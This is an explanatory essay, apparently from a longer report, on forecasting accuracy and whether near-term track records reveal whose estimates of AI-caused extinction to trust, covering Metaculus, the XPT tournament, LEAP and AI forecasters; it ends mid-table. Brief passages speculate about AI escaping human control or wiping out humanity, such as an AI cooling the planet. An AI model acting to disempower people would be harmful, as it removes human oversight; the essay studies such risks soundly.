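Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is far from chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a worse score on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. This is a fair reply to the claim that users were guessing. But always forecasting the base rate for AI questions would have scored about 0.232 on a slightly different set of questions, so users did only modestly better.

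Metaculus forecasts did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "before 2027" and "before 2028". The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. That baseline is easy to beat, however, because the range often includes values that nobody expects.

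Few of these questions were about danger. They covered topics such as company funding, export bans, new laws and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular AI question.

### Why distant forecasts can look accurate

In the table, the community prediction scores better three years ahead than one year ahead. PredictionBook, an older forecasting site for hobbyists, has far more long-range forecasts, and they show the same odd pattern. The last column gives the score users would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, which is lower when their forecasts are more confident.

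| Horizon on PredictionBook | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| More than 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts made five years ahead probably look more accurate than those made five months ahead because people ask easier questions about the distant future. Suppose a site has two questions, scored so that lower is better. One is about a close election and opens a year before the vote. Its forecast scores 0.25 at first and 0.15 a month before the answer. The other is about whether a small country will leave the United Nations and opens five years ahead. Its forecast scores 0.06 at first, 0.03 a year before the answer and 0.01 a month before. Both forecasts improve as the answer approaches. But the average score is 0.06 at five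 years, 0.14 at one year and 0.08 at one month, so the five-year forecasts look the most accurate.

PredictionBook users were more confident on distant questions, which fits this explanation. On Metaculus, questions that stay open longer are also somewhat less likely to resolve YES, which makes a good score easier to get. If one event in ten happens, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for the best constant forecast when half of events happen.

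The average score at five years is therefore not a reliable guide to the accuracy of a five-year forecast on a hard question. The fairest test is to track the same questions over time, but few questions stay open long enough.

Users of both sites also overestimated how often events would happen, and this bias grew with the horizon. This may be because people find it hard to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. A straight line fitted to PredictionBook forecasts would lower a forecast of 60% to about 55% if the question resolves within a year, and to about 41% if it takes more than five years.

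This might suggest that platforms' forecasts of extinction are too high as well, but the same line can't be used to correct them, because it turns any five-year forecast below about 13% into a negative probability.

### Only resolved questions count

Metaculus opened in 2015, so in early 2023 none of its questions could have been open for much more than eight years. On average, its questions were due to resolve almost 28 years after publication. Only 50 of 199 questions about AI had resolved.

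The questions that resolve first are not a fair sample of the whole set. Imagine 100 questions on whether various events will happen before 2050. Forecasters give each event a 20% chance, and they are perfectly calibrated. By 2030, five of the events have happened, so those questions resolve YES with a poor Brier score of 0.64 each, while the other 95 stay open. Someone who checks the record in 2030 could conclude that the forecasters badly underestimated change. By 2050, another 15 events have happened and the other 80 questions have resolved NO, which brings the average score to a much better 0.16.

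Questions about AI milestones often resolve as soon as a system passes a test, but stay open until the deadline if none does. If accuracy is checked before the deadline, forecasters will therefore tend to appear to have underestimated AI progress, even if they were right on average.

### Forecasts of ten years or more

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, looked for evidence on forecasts that look at least ten years ahead, because it makes such forecasts about its own grants. It found many old predictions but learned little from them.

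Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but it isn't obvious what counts as a city, and the available sources didn't give a figure for that year.

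Most of the forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Open Philanthropy usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the past trend, to see whether they had been difficult to make. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their accuracy.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of old forecasts, but it had some of the same problems. The study treated every prediction as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which often led to odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

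The best evidence came from Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, published in 2005, though its "long-term" forecasts mostly looked only three to five years ahead. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite the results to show that experts are no better than chance after five years. In Tetlock's later project, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were still well above chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. If their accuracy kept declining at the same pace, their forecasts might still be useful several years ahead, but the project had no questions that ran that long.

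*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) evaluates forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chance that certain events, including countries acquiring nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of event are rare, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects like these to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of succeeding.

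Someone who always predicts no change will score well on rare events, so comparing forecasters with each other is more informative. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, which suggests that knowing a subject helps with some long-range questions. The longest horizon is 25 years, about a third of the time left until 2100.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

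The LEAP panel started in 2025, so it has no track record on long-range questions yet. Its early forecasts suggest that experts underestimate short-term AI progress.

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score that any AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. With so few problems, the score is a rough measure of ability, but it reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

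The panel's next near miss was on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, 18 minutes short of the median expert's year-end forecast.

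These cases have the same selection problem as the questions that run to 2050, but the errors fit a longer pattern. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

Some groups have not been too cautious about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their accuracy on one year of benchmarks is very weak evidence that they are right about this risk, which depends on what people and AI systems do with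 those abilities.

Forecasts of larger milestones are less consistent. In August 2025, Metaculus users' median date for "weakly general AI", which the site defines by a short list of tests, was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25.

Over roughly the same period, LEAP's members raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. They rated the effect on a ten-level scale, where level 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This doesn't strictly conflict with the change on Metaculus, because AI could transform many jobs and still fail one of Metaculus' tests. But anyone using these forecasts to judge whether AI is arriving faster than expected would reach a different conclusion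 from each source.

There are two explanations for why forecasters keep underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions that some experts see the errors as one large mistake instead of many small ones. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so people who misjudged the general pace would be wrong on dozens of questions at once, and could overestimate progress next time. Others suspect that the forecasters' method is at fault. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works well for elections but may work badly when a technology improves this quickly. If the method is at fault, these forecasters' good records in other fields are a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

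### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with people at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about events that had not yet happened, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Expert human forecasters beat the best model at the time.

In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

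AI systems may match superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. This result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

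The comparison has other weaknesses. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so FRI has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that these superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating account for much of their accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI also says its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

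Good Judgment also raises the possibility that the AI systems copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the current price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the results for August 2026 and found that 442 entrants had done worse than the market price. After allowing for the large number of entrants, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close.

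Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but copying a market's price for extinction would be useless because traders have no reason to correct that price if it is wrong.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions, using a peer score in which zero means a tie. The bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals, meaning they typically gave the right answer about 1% less probability, in relative terms. A year earlier they had averaged −20, or about 18% less. The 95% confidence interval for the new result runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could be the better one. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

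In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants may not be the best forecasters in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results. All of the Cup's questions resolved within four months.

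### Can these systems see further ahead?

Much of what makes AI systems good at short-range questions helps little with questions about 2100. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes a system that read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A person could do the same with enough time. But no document published today contains comparable information about whether AI will kill everyone by 2100.

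AI systems will readily answer distant questions, but nobody can score the answers for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system made by the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US will halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that a treatment would need years of trials, and that people might not bother to use it. Its explanation also included the觀 caveat that success would be very hard without a large acceleration from AI. Long-range forecasts about medicine, energy or the economy increasingly depend on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have been least reliable on that question.

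AI systems that make forecasts seem to share this weakness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they, like the human experts, have underestimated AI progress. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at FRI say the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from the assumption.

Developers could in principle test a model's long-range forecasting without waiting decades for the results. They would train it only on text written before 2000, ask it about the following decades and score its answers immediately. People can't be tested this way because they already know what happened. However, it is difficult to keep later information out of the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters,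 but 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Over 25 years, even a small leak could give away the answers to many questions. A model that passed would also have shown only that it could forecast events such as wars, price changes and inventions, which, unlike human extinction, have happened many times before.

For now, the main advantage of AI systems on distant questions is their low price. *Hindustan Times* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Researchers could ask the same system about extinction in hundreds of ways, varying the deadline, definition and answer format, and check whether its answers are consistent.

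## Whether accuracy on near questions shows whom to trust about extinction

Neither people nor AI systems have a long record on questions that take decades to resolve. Someone choosing between two estimates of extinction risk may therefore give more weight to whoever has forecast nearer events well.

The main argument for trusting superforecasters about extinction is their accuracy on near questions. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified them, won a forecasting competition held by IARPA. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the team's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the other teams by 40%. But the questions in that research were about events a few weeks to several months away, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* notes.

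Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant outcome. FRI's 2022 tournament, the XPT, opened three months later and combined questions about 2100 with many that would resolve within a few years.

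### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. FRI has published two versions of the split between experts and superforecasters. Its main report gives 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, while its overview of the AI forecasts gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Two analysts had sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. Of the 80 experts in the main report, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-term risks in general. The "median domain expert" forecast on an AI question is therefore the median of at most 32 people's forecasts.

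*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the fourth stage, they could revise their forecasts one last time. Forecasting ended on October 31, 2022.

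FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of 59 questions. (It later counted 172 questions, presumably by treating each deadline as a separate one.) It offered prizes for arguments that persuaded other participants, for accuracy on the nearer questions and, through peer-based scoring, for predicting what other people would forecast. The dropout rate was 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts.

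### What the two groups forecast

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction here means that the population falls below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
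| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Dividing each group's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe (the last two rows) suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts 25%. Ratios of medians are a rough guide, but these two are fairly close, so most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

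Some of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. They may think the world is more fragile than the others do. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, for example on global warming or on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

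### Why neither side moved

If the participants had considered each other as reliable as themselves, their estimates would have changed a lot. A superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% who weighted their two estimates equally, using the geometric mean of odds, would both end up at about 1.1%. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though FRI paid for persuasion.

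The format may have been partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass people. Another participant described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. He often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had to reread his notes to remember his own reasoning.

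McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. His main success was with someone who was deeply puzzled by how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But he probably had other doubts that they didn't discuss.

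More time might not have narrowed the disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in FRI's later study of opposed groups spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views hardly converged.

In the 2025 journal version of the tournament report, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the deadlock. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing the evidence methodically and updating on it like ideal statisticians. They would have been freer to do this with forecasts for 2100, which almost certainly won't be in a position to embarrass them, than with forecasts for 2024, which could be proved wrong within two years.

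Karger and colleagues found two things that support this. People strongly convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The pattern in the worried participants' forecasts could have an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people, perhaps in the 2040s, would sincerely give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. This explains less well why they misjudged other people's views, because a person can hold an unusual opinion and know that it is unusual. Both findings concern the worried participants, but the sceptics were no more likely to be corrected.

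### The experts' links to effective altruism

Critics of the experts' figures object that FRI recruited an unusual set of experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in it consider extinction by AI a leading problem. FRI acknowledged in its report that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of experts on these risks.

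To see how much this could matter, suppose that 42 of 100 experts had attended a meetup and that all 42 gave forecasts above the median. Only 8 of the other 58 would then be above it, and the median of those 58 would be near the 29th percentile of the whole group. How far below 3% that is depends on how widely the forecasts were spread. The real effect would be smaller, because some people who go to meetups surely gave low estimates.

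The objection doesn't show that the high estimates are wrong, or even that the movement caused them. A researcher may worry about AI because of people she met at these events, or she may attend them because she was already worried. People who dismiss the risk of extinction rarely make a career of studying it, so specialists will tend to be worried wherever they are recruited. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on such risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

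A commenter on FRI's announcement argued that joining was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already spends free time on forecasting tournaments. An academic who agrees to debate human extinction with strangers for months is probably very open to unconventional ideas, and dropout may have made the sample more unusual still, because those who stay to the end may be even more open to such ideas. The commenter suggested giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on other subjects.

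Another possible influence is FRI's background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, which may have pulled people towards that figure. But both groups received the same list, so it can't explain the gap between them unless the experts were more easily swayed.

### How the near questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Those 38 were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

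Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

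However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that predicts the current trend will continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" method, but they did not beat the trend method.

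Trusting whoever did best on near questions would give an estimate of extinction risk that hardly anyone would accept for a new technology. A straight line drawn through past data did best on those questions. Humanity has never died out, and its numbers have been growing, so both simple methods put the risk at about zero. The simple methods did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

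FRI also divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. As a group, the most accurate forecasters in the tournament therefore had no distinctive view of extinction for a reader to adopt.

### Whether the AI results favour the experts

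The two groups scored equally overall, but both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

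| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If each group were a single forecaster and the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But AI's abilities tend to improve together, and if all four results depended on the general pace of progress, they would count for little more than a single result, and the factor would be between two and four.

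The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. In 2023 a leak suggested that OpenAI had already spent $63 million on training GPT-4, close to the experts' forecast and nearly twice the superforecasters'.

So the experts judged more accurately how fast AI was improving, but someone who relied on them in 2022 would still have thought a gold-level performance by 2025 very unlikely.

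### Green technology

On green technology, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

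Perhaps specialists always expect their own technology to advance quickly, and this happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the AI experts were partly lucky and deserve less credit for the four results above.

This argument has some force, because the errors on green technology count against a general rule that specialists forecast technology better than superforecasters. But the domain experts on climate questions and those on AI questions were different people. There were at most nine climate specialists, and their mistakes about hydrogen are little evidence of an AI researcher's judgement. Equal accuracy over all 38 questions doesn't offset the results on AI either, because a superforecaster's good answers about nuclear weapons don't make up for poor ones about language models when the reader wants to know about AI.

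### Could 38 questions reveal a link?

A correlation near zero may mean that short-range accuracy is unrelated to views on extinction, or that the test was too weak to detect a relationship. The number of participants is not the test's main weakness. If all 169 are included and there is no true correlation, the measured correlation will usually fall between −0.15 and 0.15, so a much larger one would have stood out.

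The number of questions matters more. A person's score on 38 questions depends partly on skill and partly on luck, and luck hides some of any real link:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill. If it is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is barely detectable in a sample of 169 people. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which FRI would probably have noticed.

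The accuracy scores could well have low reliability, because the questions about AI depend heavily on each other and the many unlikely events that didn't happen barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. But the scores clearly separated participants from the public, so they are not just noise. FRI's result makes a strong link between accuracy and views on extinction unlikely, but FRI could easily have missed a weak one. Accuracy on AI questions alone could also be linked to views on AI risk, even if accuracy across all subjects is not.

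Some evidence from outside the tournament points towards higher estimates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had singled out a few forecasters who repeatedly did well in his annual forecasting contest. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that three of them, Metaculus, Peter Wildeford and the forecasting team Samotsvety, all gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample is tiny and that ties within the forecasting community could account for the result.

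### Wrong about speed or wrong about danger

The near questions on AI were about what AI systems would be able to do, and extinction depends on more than that. Roughly:

chance of extinction by AI = chance that AGI arrives in time × chance that it then kills everyone

The surprises on benchmarks bear mainly on the first factor, and FRI's data gives some idea of how much that factor matters. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1%, compared with 0.38% without the assumption. Even the higher estimate is only a third of the experts' 3%. The experts' figure would presumably also rise under the same assumption, which would make the gap larger still.

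McCluskey similarly guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would be this century. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about nearer AI outcomes than about AI risk. The two groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks by 2030, and most participants in both expected AGI by 2100. Yet the groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone differed by a factor of eight.

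In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. Metaculus users, by contrast, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Scott Alexander calculated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the same proportional increase would take the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%. But he doubted that they would see faster progress as a reason to raise their estimate. Faster progress is more dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to learn how to control AI, and he thought people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% were unlikely to be reasoning that way.

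How much an error about the speed of AI progress should reduce trust in a low extinction estimate depends on the reasons for the estimate. Some superforecasters gave a low figure mainly because they thought AI was mostly hype, and the benchmark results undermine that reason. Others argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. A gold-level performance in mathematics barely weakens that argument. Similarly, an expert with a high estimate who correctly expected rapid progress has shown some understanding of the technology, but hasn't yet shown that she is right about what goals an AI would have or how people would respond.

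### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, but those about catastrophe itself will probably provide very little evidence. The superforecasters' medians for 2030 were 0.01% for a global catastrophe caused by AI and 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction, so no one will be surprised if neither happens by then.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed most sharply about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Either way, it would mainly be another test of views on how fast AI will progress, and it depends on one man's judgement.

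Other questions are closer to AI's effects on the world, including the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These questions will help show whom to trust only where the two groups gave different answers. Both groups, for instance, expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome can't show which group is more accurate.

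The 2030 results will be a better test of whether forecasting skill lasts. FRI plans to compare accuracy over about two years with accuracy over eight, and eventually with forecasts for 2050. It also wants to know whether people who do well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. If the forecasters who did well over two years also do well over eight, that would be some reason to trust their judgement further ahead, though 2100 was 78 years away when they made their forecasts. If they do no better than the rest over eight years, there will be little reason to expect them to do better over 78.

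## What an estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe rests on, and whether policy can use it

Even if a good record on near-term questions doesn't show whose estimate of extinction to trust, readers can still examine how forecasters arrived at their figures. Narayanan and Kapoor did this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, and concluded that nobody has a method good enough for a government to act on the results.

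### Frequencies, theories and judgement

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, as a car insurer does when it sets a price from the accident rates of similar drivers. She can also derive the probability from a theory that has passed tests. Otherwise she has to ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Scientists can use frequencies and theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has ever seen one, and a sceptic can check every step. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to catastrophic ones. From nuclear test data and a few assumptions from physics, they can also work out how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

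Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for AI. No past event is similar enough to calculate a frequency from, and the outcome depends on technology and politics, which nobody knows how to model mathematically. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than those behind the asteroid calculation. Even if it were right, nobody could infer from it whether people would lose control of the AI.

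That leaves judgement, which people often accept without an explanation if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. But a record of calling many elections correctly would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is also too different from anything forecasters have been tested on.

The judgements also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the tournament's graph. Participants explained their reasoning in writing but rarely used quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. They speculated, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out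 humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a large error could go unnoticed in a forecaster's record even if the questions were similar. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster will get the better log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

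These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the log score, and only about 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1%. FRI's experiment with rare causes of death tests for this kind of error, but a forecaster could do well in it and still be badly wrong about AI.

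### Choosing a reference class

Choosing a reference class is a problem for ordinary forecasts too. By 2015, no country had left the euro, but Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different set of past data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, whereas the choice can change an estimate for extinction by AI by a factor of thousands.

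The table gives rough answers from several candidates. The row on mammals assumes a typical species lasts about a million years. The rows on technologies use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a disaster on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without one.

| Reference class | What happened | Suggested chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.007% |
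| New technologies, if 1,000 count | None killed everyone | 0.1% |
| New technologies, if 20 count | None killed everyone | 4.5% |
| Human societies conquered by stronger ones | Most lost control of their affairs, but many of their people survived | Well below the chance of disempowerment |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | All died out | Close to 100% |

None of these reference classes fits well. Most mammals never had to deal with a technology of their own making, earlier technologies had no goals, and Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*. People who see AI as a tool will compare it to earlier technologies, while those who see it as a rival will prefer the comparison with other human species. But much of their disagreement is about whether advanced AI will behave like a tool or a rival, so choosing a reference class partly assumes the answer.

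A risk can still be large when it has no good reference class. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology imagines reliable news that aliens will reach Earth in 20 years. There would be no past cases or tested theory to predict what they would do, but it would be foolish not to prepare. The comparison works only if advanced AI is as certain to arrive as the aliens, which sceptics dispute.

### Multiplying the steps

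Forecasters can try to do without a reference class by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and estimating each one. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, published a six-step model that gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to about 10%.

Bates adapted the model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey set no deadline, assumed that AGI would be invented, and covered only disasters in which AI is out of human control. Each step in the table assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

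| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
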